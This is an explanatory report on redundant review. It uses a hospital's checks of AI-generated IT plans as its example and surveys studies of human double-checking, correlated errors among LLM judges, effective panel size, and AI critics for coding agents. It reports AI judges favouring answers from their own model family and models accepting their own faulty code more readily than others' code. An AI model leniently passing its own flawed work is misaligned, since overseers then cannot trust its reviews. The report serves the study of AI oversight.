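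B could skip the plans that A has already rejected, which would save about 130 hours. But B would then know that A had accepted every plan in the queue, and the test measured reviewers who didn't know each other's verdicts.

Using B only where flaws are common saves more time. Suppose 1,000 of the plans contain an irreversible step, and half of the 200 flawed plans are among them. If B reviews only those 1,000, with the same error rates, B stops 5 additional flawed plans and sends back about 43 additional sound ones. The time spent per additional flawed plan stopped falls from 247 hours to about 49. The other 5 flawed plans that B could have stopped go ahead, but staff can more easily reverse their damage.

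### Veto, majority vote or discussion

If the hospital could not tolerate 466 additional false rejections, it might stop a plan only when both reviewers object. Then only about 25 sound plans would be stopped, but 60 flawed plans would go ahead, compared with 40 under A alone, because a miss by either reviewer would be enough to let a plan through.

A majority vote needs at least three reviewers. Suppose each misses 20% of flawed plans and rejects 5% of sound ones. The table shows what happens to the same 10,000 plans if the misses are unrelated, and if 30 of the 200 flaws are hidden from everyone. (In the second case, each reviewer misses the other flaws less often, so that every individual still misses 40 in total.)

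| Rule | Flawed plans accepted, unrelated misses | Flawed plans accepted, 30 flaws hidden from everyone | Sound plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 40 | 40 | 490 |
| Any of three can veto | 2 | 30 | 1,398 |
| Majority of three decides | 21 | 32 | 71 |

When reviewers' misses are unrelated, a veto looks attractive for dangerous plans because it stops nearly all the flawed ones. But with 30 hidden flaws, giving each of three reviewers a veto stops only two more flawed plans than a majority vote does, and holds up about 1,300 more sound ones. The case for a veto therefore depends on the misses being fairly unrelated. A majority vote, in turn, relies on each reviewer finding more than half of the flaws, which wasn't true of the students who classified blood cells in Epping and colleagues' study.

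These figures hold only if the reviewers' false rejections are unrelated. If the reviewers tend to object to the same sound plans, a veto rejects fewer sound plans than the table shows, and a majority vote rejects more.

Reviewers can also discuss the plans they disagree about. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish trial in which a scan went to a consensus conference if an AI system flagged it, even if no radiologist had. A similar discussion of plans would clear up many false rejections with little effort. But the majority could talk the one person who noticed the flaw out of the objection, so the objector should be able to insist on a test.

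### Pairs who work separately, and pairs who don't

In an experiment much like the seeding test, Cymek had 60 people search blurred images for the letter E among similar-looking Fs. The task imitated mammography, and only 10% of the 320 images contained an E. Some people worked alone. Others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair, but their computers weren't connected and none of them saw a partner's marks.

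People working alone found 39.8% of the targets, and pairs found 70.9%. Two independent people who each find 39.8% should together find 63.7%. (Cymek prints 64.9%, but the accompanying formula gives 63.7%.) The pairs did better than that partly because their members found more individually, about 50% for first inspectors and 46% for second inspectors, though neither rate was statistically significantly different from the solo group's. Putting the published averages into the formula for the joint miss rate gives a phi of only about 0.07.

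These participants were not working from a shared false document. Several of them found each target, so most misses were probably individual lapses, which a second reviewer is good at catching. However, the pairs raised more false alarms, averaging 3.0 compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

In a second experiment, the second inspector saw the first one's marks and spent significantly less time searching, but the pairs still found more than people working alone.

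A second checker may be less attentive when the first is reliable. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students inspect pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half received boards on which a robot had already marked the defects it found. The robot marked every defect in the first three blocks of boards and then missed five. On average, students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five (a 34% miss rate), while students working alone found 4.2 (16%).

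The students who followed the robot still uncovered almost all of each board and did not rush. Cymek and colleagues suspect that they paid less attention. If so, a manager can't detect the problem by recording how long a reviewer spends on a plan. The test was small, with five defects per person, but its setup resembles a common arrangement in plan review, where an AI system checks the plan first and a person gets its comments.

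### Double-checking medicines

For decades, hospitals have required two nurses to check certain medicines. To see whether this works, Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, sent observers to nine wards of a children's hospital, where they watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients and recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked a dose then compared it with the patient's records to identify errors.

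Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses.

| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

In a primed check, one nurse gives the other information that may influence the result, such as the dose the first nurse has calculated. The second nurse then tends to confirm that number instead of calculating one. These nurses followed the hospital's rules nearly all the time, but their checks had almost none of the independence that makes a second check valuable. As *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* notes, a signature for a check doesn't mean the check was independent.

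Where policy required double-checking, it was not significantly associated with fewer errors. The odds of an error with a double check were 0.89 times the odds without one (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so the result is compatible with a useful benefit or a modest harm. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

Nurses chose to double-check 416 of the other 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those 416 (odds ratio 0.71, confidence interval 0.54 to 0.95). Perhaps people check more carefully when they have a reason to. But the double-checks weren't randomly assigned, so these doses, or the nurses who gave them, may have differed in other ways.

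The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether they work. Other research doesn't settle the question either. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found 13 studies of widely varying quality. Only three were randomised, and one of those took place in a simulation. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants completed a median of only one of the seven items in the double check.

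The hospital's IT department could easily prime its second reviewer too. If the administrator forwards a plan with the note "backup confirmed in runbook, looks fine", the reviewer will probably look for that line in the runbook. A better request would name the step and let the reviewer find out whether the backup works.

### When the first reviewer relies on the second

Adding a reviewer can also change how the existing one behaves. After 11 September 2001, the United States hurried to put more guards at its nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure.

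Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, sets out Sagan's three reasons why adding guards can backfire. Each new guard might be an insider working for the attackers, who could defeat the whole force at once (a common-mode failure). Guards may slacken because they expect others to do the job, which Sagan called social shirking. And an organisation that feels safer may take bigger risks, which he called overcompensation.

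Sagan illustrated shirking with a simple model in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed that if each new guard instead lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current value, the team's overall effectiveness no longer collapses as guards are added. The figures below follow from these assumptions, with each guard succeeding or failing independently.

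| Guards | Sagan: minus 15 points each | Bunn: minus 15% each | Bunn: minus 5% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The second guard still helps in Sagan's version, but shirking takes away about half of the gain, and a third guard adds nothing. Without shirking, two guards would be 94% effective. Bunn also suggests that guards who feel outnumbered might run away, in which case adding guards would make each one more effective. He points out that no published data show which curve is right.

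Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's ideas in a computer simulation. Insider threats made security fall as the guard force grew. Shirking mainly wasted guards, but it also made the insider problem worse. The results only show what follows from the simulation's assumptions, but they suggest that a shared cause of failure is more dangerous than laziness.

There is some experimental evidence of shirking. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people had to check an automated system while doing other tasks. Those who shared the checking with a partner, and expected only the pair's results to count, found 25% fewer of the system's failures than people working alone. The partners' combined results were no better than one person's. When partners expected feedback on their individual results, they worked as hard as people working alone, and the pairs did better than one person.

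In the earlier example, B catches a quarter of A's misses. If A becomes less careful after B joins and misses 54 flaws instead of 40, 40 or 41 still get past both reviewers, and the hospital has gained nothing. The hospital should measure A's miss rate on seeded flaws before and after B joins, and show each reviewer their own results.

Bunn recommended much the same for guards, using exercises in which mock attackers try to break in. He noted that guards are less likely to shirk during these exercises because they know when one is happening. This is another reason to hide the seeded flaws among plan reviewers' real work.

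### Double reading of mammograms

The largest trials of replacing a human reviewer with an AI one are in breast screening. In Britain, two radiologists read every mammogram, and fewer than 1% of mammograms show signs of cancer. Cymek reviews earlier studies of the second reading. In some studies it detected slightly more cancers, in some it made no difference, and in others the additional false alarms outweighed the benefit.

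The ScreenTrustCAD trial in Stockholm had a design similar to the seeding test because different readers judged the same scans. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* reports that the trial covered 55,581 women and compared two radiologists with one radiologist plus an AI system. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), and AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). So adding a radiologist to the AI increased the number of cancers found by about 6%.

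The radiologists didn't see the AI's results while reading, which kept their judgements separate. But counts of cancers found at screening leave out those that every reader missed. To learn about those, researchers have to follow the women and count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. (Some of these are new tumours, so not every interval cancer is a miss.)

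The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading of their mammograms (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The AI sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

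| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* also reports that the AI cut the reading work by 44.2%. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's standard of being no more than 20% worse, but it doesn't establish that AI-supported reading leaves fewer interval cancers. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (*p* = 0.031).

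In MASAI, the AI both decided which scans got a second radiologist and advised the radiologists, so Gommers and colleagues can't say how much each contributed to the improvement. The result still supports giving the second human review to the riskiest cases. Plans are a harder case, though, because they vary more than mammograms, which all show the same part of the body. Researchers also eventually learn which women had cancer, while a hospital may never find out that an accepted plan was flawed.

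A larger British trial, EDITH, began in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. At least one radiologist will still read every scan, according to Zhang's report for the news agency Xinhua, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026). If AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as the current system, some scans may need only one radiologist in future.

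## Choosing AI reviewers whose errors differ

AI reviewers need much less staff time than human ones, so the hospital could have several of them read every plan. Its current AI reviewer runs on the same language model as the planner. The hospital could give that model a new prompt, switch to another company's model, or have nine models vote. These options help only if the new reviewers make different mistakes from the planner and from each other.

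Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which AI models answer test questions or grade the answers. Researchers know the right answers, so they can count the errors that models share. They call a grading model a judge.

### How often different models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

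| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Even two very different models could agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But some pairs agreed far more often than that could explain. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Pairing those two would have given a buyer almost no variety.

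More accurate models also shared more errors. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer about 13.5 percentage points more often, while a shared developer added only 2.2 points. On the Hugging Face data, higher accuracy added about 5 points, a shared developer added 6.6, and a shared base architecture added 7.6.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure of similarity called CAPA. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so CAPA subtracts the agreement that we would expect from two unrelated models of the same accuracy:

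CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%. When both are wrong, they pick the same one of the three wrong options a third of the time, which adds 1.3%. Chance agreement is therefore 65.3%. If the models actually agree on 75% of questions, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. A value of 0 means that they agree no more than unrelated models would. (If the models report how likely they think each option is, CAPA uses those probabilities instead of only the final answers.)

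Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar errors. Errors were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. More accurate reviewers are therefore likely to find more flaws, but they are also more likely to miss the same flaws as each other.

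### Judges that favour models like themselves

An AI reviewer can share errors with the planner as well as with other reviewers. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models that were less accurate than the judges themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer.

Goel and colleagues tested whether AI judges favor models that resemble them, using 9 judges and 39 models. The judges decided whether written answers to 8,707 questions were right, without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, rated a much smaller Qwen model as correct 71% of the time and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time, even though the small Qwen model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and Llama scored 51%. Across all the judges, models that resembled the judge got higher marks even after adjusting for accuracy, with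 correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. This doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher marks, since nobody can yet make a model less similar without also changing its abilities.

A judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better, so the preference alone doesn't show favouritism. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) accounted for this by comparing different judges on the same answers. The Qwen judge preferred Qwen's answers in 62.0% of comparisons (counting ties as half), while judges from three other families preferred them in 54.4%. The difference of 7.6 percentage points is a better estimate of favouritism than the 62.0%. Across the four families tested, this difference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points, although no judge assessed its own answers.

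The judges may have preferred text that they were more likely to generate themselves. They assigned about twice the probability to the words in answers from their own model family, and adjusting for this shrank the family effect by 61%. The judges were older open models, and their verdicts were not very consistent. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, the verdict changed in 55.4% of cases.

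Hiding the author's name doesn't solve the problem of AI judges favouring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which used medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and showing the names changed the bias by only about 8%. Removing the scoring instructions didn't weaken it either. But *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested three model families for this bias and found no significant effect in any of them.

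The hospital should still avoid using the planner's own model as its only reviewer. A few points of favouritism could matter a lot if they came from cases where the reviewer shares the planner's mistake, though they would matter little when choosing between two good answers.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

To find out how much independent information a panel provides, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The experiment went as follows:

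1. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In two of them, MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the other, AlphaNLI, the judge picks the likelier of two explanations for what happened between two events.
2. For each item, 100 people had already given an answer. Kohli treated the most common one as correct.
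3. Each judge answered every item separately, and Kohli marked each answer as right or wrong.
4. Kohli calculated phi, the error correlation, for all 36 pairs of judges. On MNLI it averaged 0.391.

The average phi can be converted into an effective number of reviewers, the number of fully independent reviewers who would provide as much information as the panel. In the derivation, each judge scores 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If every judge's score has the same variance, *v*, and every pair of scores has the same correlation, phi, then each pair's covariance is phi × *v*.

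The variance of the sum of *k* scores is made up of *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances. Averaging divides the sum by *k*, and therefore its variance by *k*²:

variance of the average = [*k* × *v* + *k*(*k* − 1) × phi × *v*] / *k*² = *v* × [1 + (*k* − 1) × phi] / *k*

For *n* independent judges, phi is 0 and the variance is *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

*n* = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × phi]

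With nine judges and a phi of 0.391, *n* is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding judges who overlap as much as these nine would bring *n* closer to 1/phi, which is about 2.6, but never past it.

| Judges | Effective number at phi = 0.391 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 2.52 |

The real pairs had correlations ranging from 0.161 to 0.603, but a method that doesn't assume equal correlations gives almost the same answer, 2.16.

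Kohli then compared the panel's majority vote with the best single judge and with a simulation of nine judges that made the same kinds of error independently.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Nine independent judges (simulated) | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Effective number, AI panel | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
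| Effective number, people (estimated) | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 |

The panel beat the best judge only on MNLI, by two items in a thousand. But Kohli needed the correct answers to know which judge was best, and someone who picked a single judge without them could have done worse than the panel.

Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing ten answers at random for each item from the pool of 100. The comparison also favours people because it counts whatever most of them said as correct, so a mistake that most people make doesn't count as a mistake.

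All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of the MNLI items, and they were right on 90.9% of these. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous panel would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time instead of 9.1%. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Unanimity is therefore evidence that an answer is right, but much weaker evidence than it would be if the judges' errors were independent.

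### What the effective number leaves out

The effective number describes how much the average of the judges' errors varies. It doesn't directly measure how many flaws a panel would catch, which also depends on how the panel decides.

Suppose two plan reviewers each miss 20% of flaws, with a phi of 0.391. By the formula for joint misses in the previous section, both miss 0.04 + 0.391 × 0.16, or 10.3% of flaws. The effective number is only 1.44, but under a veto rule the second reviewer still stops nearly half of the flawed plans that the first accepted. (It also sends back more sound ones.)

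A majority vote loses much of the advantage of having reviewers whose errors differ, because two reviewers who make the same mistake outvote one who doesn't. Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested every possible group of three models from pools of 20 to 30. In every group, the strongest model got at least one question wrong that another member answered correctly. Yet the majority vote beat the strongest model in only 9.95% of groups on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, 4.68% on a test of common misconceptions, and 0.61% on questions that required combining several documents.

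A panel can sometimes outperform every one of its judges, as in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels. The panel did this even though its judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which made the 21 judges equivalent to about 2.6 with independent errors.

### Whether a new prompt or vendor is enough

*SynthAVE* also suggests that changing a judge's model family adds more variety than changing its prompt. The average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

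Kohli found a much smaller difference between families, with same-company pairs having a phi only 0.047 higher than other pairs. The three most similar pairs all combined judges from different companies, led by Claude and Gemini (0.603). Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number to 1.93. With all nine judges, rewording the prompt hardly changed the effective number (2.17), and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. But Kohli gave every judge the same new prompt each time, so these results don't show what would happen if each judge had different instructions.

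Using different types of AI judge may not make their errors differ much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Possible reasons include similar training, unclear scoring rules and disagreement among the human raters, but the data weren't enough to tell which were responsible.

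A different vendor is therefore a reasonable first guess, but the overlap between two particular models can be high or low whoever made them.

### Whether better vote-counting helps

If judges share errors, it might help to count their votes more cleverly. Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about this.

Kohli tried giving more weight to accurate judges and using the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's typical errors from the votes alone. At best, these closed 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of nine independent judges. A further method, which weighted judges using the correlations between them, closed 20.6% of the gap on another task but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI. Kohli concludes that the problem lies in the judges rather than in how their votes are combined.

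Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, report much larger gains. Their method uses the fact that the way judges agree can itself reveal the answer. Suppose two reviewers behave as follows:

| | Both accept | One accepts | Both reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound plans | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Flawed plans | 30% | 10% | 60% |

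If the two reviewers' individual error rates are equal within each row, each is right about 60% of sound plans and 65% of flawed ones, which is better than chance. But they are more likely to both accept a plan if it is flawed than if it is sound. A majority vote would accept a plan that both accept, even though that plan has a 60% chance of being flawed if half of all plans are flawed.

For yes-or-no questions, the method of Balasubramanian and colleagues adds up a score and answers yes if the score is at least zero:

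score = *b*<sub>0</sub> + Σ *a*<sub>*j*</sub>*J*<sub>*j*</sub> + Σ *b*<sub>*jk*</sub>*J*<sub>*j*</sub>*J*<sub>*k*</sub>

*J*<sub>*j*</sub> is 1 if judge *j* votes yes and 0 if not, *a*<sub>*j*</sub> is the weight of that vote, and *b*<sub>0</sub> is a starting value that reflects how common each answer is. The last sum, which ordinary weighted voting leaves out, is over pairs of judges, and *b*<sub>*jk*</sub> adjusts the score when judges *j* and *k* both vote yes. In the example above, *b*<sub>*jk*</sub> would be negative.

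The method works without the correct answers. It starts with guesses, uses them to estimate how the judges behave when each answer is correct, uses those estimates to improve the guesses, and repeats.

| | Kohli | Balasubramanian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Nine models, seven families | Ten models, four companies |
| Tasks | Sentence relationships, explanations and preferences between two answers | Whether a passage answers a question, a comment is toxic, or a summary is correct |
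| What the counting uses | Mainly each judge's own error rates | Error rates, and how pairs agree when each answer is correct |
| Data | 1,000 items per task, with correct answers for some methods | 1,000 to 3,000 items per task, without correct answers |
| Compared with | Simulated independent judges and the best single judge | Majority voting, weighted and unweighted |
| Result | At most 11% of the gap closed by a stable method | Accuracy up from 82.0% to 91.2%, 69.4% to 79.2%, and 73.7% to 80.1% |

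These results can both be right. Kohli didn't test methods that let the pattern of agreement depend on the correct answer, so Kohli's results don't rule such methods out. Balasubramanian and colleagues' method beat weighted voting, but they don't report whether it beat the best single judge, which was often harder to beat than weighted voting in Kohli's tests. *CARE* (2026), which adjusts for influences such as judges' shared preference for long answers, also reports gains over majority voting and averaging.

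The hospital could collect 1,000 plans in about nine working days. But if 2% are flawed, only 20 would show how the reviewers behave on flawed plans, which is very few for estimating dozens of weights. The method also can't help with the broken backup if the reviewers vote on that plan exactly as they would on a sound one.

### Thirty-two newer judges

A larger panel of newer models carried no more information than Kohli's nine older ones. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 models from ten companies, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, on the same three kinds of item. The panel's effective number was 1.97 on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI.

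Solving the formula for average phi gives 0.43 to 0.49 for these figures, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for Kohli's panel. The higher average fits the earlier finding that better models share more errors, but Li and colleagues also included more models from the same companies, which could raise it.

The panel did somewhat better on other measures. It reproduced the spread of human opinion about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human answers would, and its errors were as varied as those of 4.2 to 6.5 such answers. These measures are useful for finding out what people think, but the count of about two votes is more relevant to a reviewer deciding whether a plan is flawed.

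Li and colleagues also found that replacing one or two models could improve a panel made up of the five or seven most accurate ones. In all eight tests, some replacement made the panel both more accurate (by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points) and more varied (by 25% to 56%). The removed models ranked between 1st and 6th in accuracy, and the added ones between 15th and 32nd. The panels were chosen and tested on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new ones.

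A weak model doesn't make a good reviewer just because its errors differ from another model's. Donghwan Kim shows that one measure of diversity, the share of questions that at least one of two models gets wrong, mostly reflects how inaccurate the models are. Anyone who chose models by that measure would end up with bad ones. It is better to count the errors two models share and to check that adding the weaker one improves the result.

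### How far this applies to plans

All of these judges assessed short items with known answers. A plan may be several pages long, and its reviewer can ask questions or inspect the real system. Reviewers have more chances to notice different things in longer material, but relying on the same runbook can lead them to make the same mistakes. The average phi for plan reviewers could therefore be lower or higher than 0.391.

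Some of the overlap also comes from ambiguous items. Kohli took a third of the items from those people disagreed about most, where a judge's answer may be reasonable even if it differs from the majority's.

The figures for people give a rough idea of how much ambiguous items contribute to overlapping errors. Kohli drew each person's answer independently, so only the item itself could make their errors overlap. People's effective numbers imply a phi of about 0.08 to 0.16, which is between a fifth and a half of the AI judges' phi, depending on the dataset. Ambiguity is unlikely to explain the rest, because the nine AI judges had an effective number of only 2.67 even on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed.

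### Choosing reviewers for the hospital

The hospital can measure the overlap on its own plans with the seeding test from the previous section. AI reviewers can check the 200 seeded plans without taking up 40 hours of anyone's time, so the hospital could test many candidates. The seeded flaws should include some that the planner has introduced in the past, because a reviewer that resembles the planner is especially likely to accept those. The hospital should repeat the test after each model update, since an update could change which flaws a reviewer misses.

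The hospital should then start with the single reviewer that performs best, counting both misses and false rejections, and use the cost rule from the previous section to decide whether to add a second. If no candidate is worth adding, another eight similar models would mostly add cost, and the hospital would do better to spend the money on a trial restore. Outside evidence can remove errors that a whole panel shares, as it did in *JuryProbe*.

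The hospital shouldn't let a unanimous panel replace the check before the deletion, because nine models that read the same outdated runbook could all accept the plan. Disagreement is more useful because it shows where the panel is least reliable. The administrator can look first at the plans the models disagree on.

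## Setting up an AI reviewer that improves the work

Once the hospital has picked a model to review its plans, it has to decide what to show the model, whether to let it test anything, and what happens when the model objects. Three experiments from late 2026 bear on these choices, and they seem to disagree. In one, a cheap AI critic made seven coding models noticeably more accurate. In another, ten leading models could barely tell correct code from incorrect code. In the third, a reviewing model from another company found many errors that a second review by the original model missed, but perhaps only because the other company's model was a better reviewer.

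### A critic that could test the work

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of checking a coding agent's work. A harness is the software that gives a model tools and decides when the model has finished. Thirteen of the 17 only prompted the agent to check itself, and the other four gave the finished work to a separate critic.

They tested the designs with seven coding models on about 30 tasks from each of two collections, usually three times per task. Terminal-Bench contains command-line jobs such as configuring a server, and SWE-bench Verified contains reported problems from real software projects. Without added checking, the models solved 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks.

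| Who checks, and when | Terminal-Bench, points gained | SWE-bench, points gained | Cost relative to no added checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, told at the start | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 0.93 to 1.08 |
| The agent, reminded as it works | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.85 to 1.12 |
| The agent, when it tries to finish | 0.7 to 6.0 | −0.5 to 6.2 | Up to 1.76 |
| A separate critic | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 |

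The critic was always the same inexpensive model, Qwen3.7-Plus. It started each review in a fresh context, without the conversation that produced the work. It received the task and a list of the agent's changes to the files, and in two of the four designs it also received the agent's whole session, including its reasoning and the commands it ran. It could run its own checks in the agent's live workspace but was told not to alter the work. If it objected, the agent received its findings and revised the work once, and the harness accepted the revision without another review.

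One task asked for a search pattern that finds dates in log lines containing an internet address. The agent's pattern passed the agent's own tests. The critic then tried a line with the date before the address, and the pattern missed the date. The agent saw the failed example and fixed the pattern.

The critic's instructions encouraged this kind of test. It had to list the task's requirements, ask where a solution that looked right could still be wrong, run the finished product instead of rereading the code, and work out the expected answer for itself. It could approve a requirement only after a check had shown that the work met it.

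On Terminal-Bench, the best critic saw the whole session and produced a gain of 9.5 points, compared with 6.9 without the session. On SWE-bench, the best critic saw only the task and the changes and produced a gain of 6.6 points, compared with 3.9 with the session. Both critics had instructions to start from the task's requirements rather than the agent's claims.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test why the two benchmarks differed. One possible reason is that a SWE-bench solution consists of changes to files, so a list of those changes shows the whole solution. A Terminal-Bench job can involve steps that such a list leaves out, such as starting services or changing settings, and the critic could use the session to see where to look. On SWE-bench, the session might mostly add the agent's own reasons for believing it was right.

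It could also be chance, because both differences are smaller than 3.3 points, the equivalent of one task in 30. The SWE-bench gains also depend heavily on one model, Kimi-K2.7-Code. Without it, the average gains for the four critic designs range from 1.9 to 4.8 points. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing the critic the task and the changes by default, partly because reading whole sessions cost more.

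### Reviewers that could barely tell right from wrong

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) got much worse results from stronger models. It built 280 chains of 20 programming requests each from the histories of 140 open-source projects. In a chain, the agent carries out each request on the code it left after the previous one, and hidden tests from the projects' developers check whether each request succeeded. Ten models completed 95% of requests on average when given them separately, but only 51% of the chains.

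For the review experiment, Cuadron and Gupta paired 109 wrong implementations by each of ten models with correct implementations of the same requests by the same model. All ten models then judged all 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written them. They were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|
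| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% |

Seven lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, and three strict ones, all from OpenAI, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. They differed mainly in their threshold for rejecting code. Youden's *J* removes most of that difference. It is the share of wrong code rejected plus the share of correct code accepted, minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and perfect judgement scores 1. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 0.15.

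BOBA's reviewers could run the code, as Zhang and colleagues' critic could, so that doesn't explain the difference. They worked in a fresh container (an isolated copy of the system) and wrote and ran tests in 94% to 98% of reviews. Their tests were the problem, since a reviewer's tests failed the wrong version and passed the correct one in only 2% to 13% of pairs. In a separate exercise, four models wrote tests from the written request alone, and the developers' correct code passed only 30% to 56% of these sets of tests. A model that misreads a request will presumably write tests with the same misreading.

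The experiment also adds evidence against having the model that wrote a plan review it. The three OpenAI reviewers accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong code, compared with 37% to 52% of other models' wrong code. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others'. Four of the ten reviewers showed no clear difference between the two.

### How a poor judge can still improve the work

Zhang and colleagues measured whether the final work was right, whereas BOBA's review experiment measured whether the verdict was right. The final work can be right even when the verdict is wrong, because an agent that gets a mistaken objection can recheck sound work and leave it unchanged.

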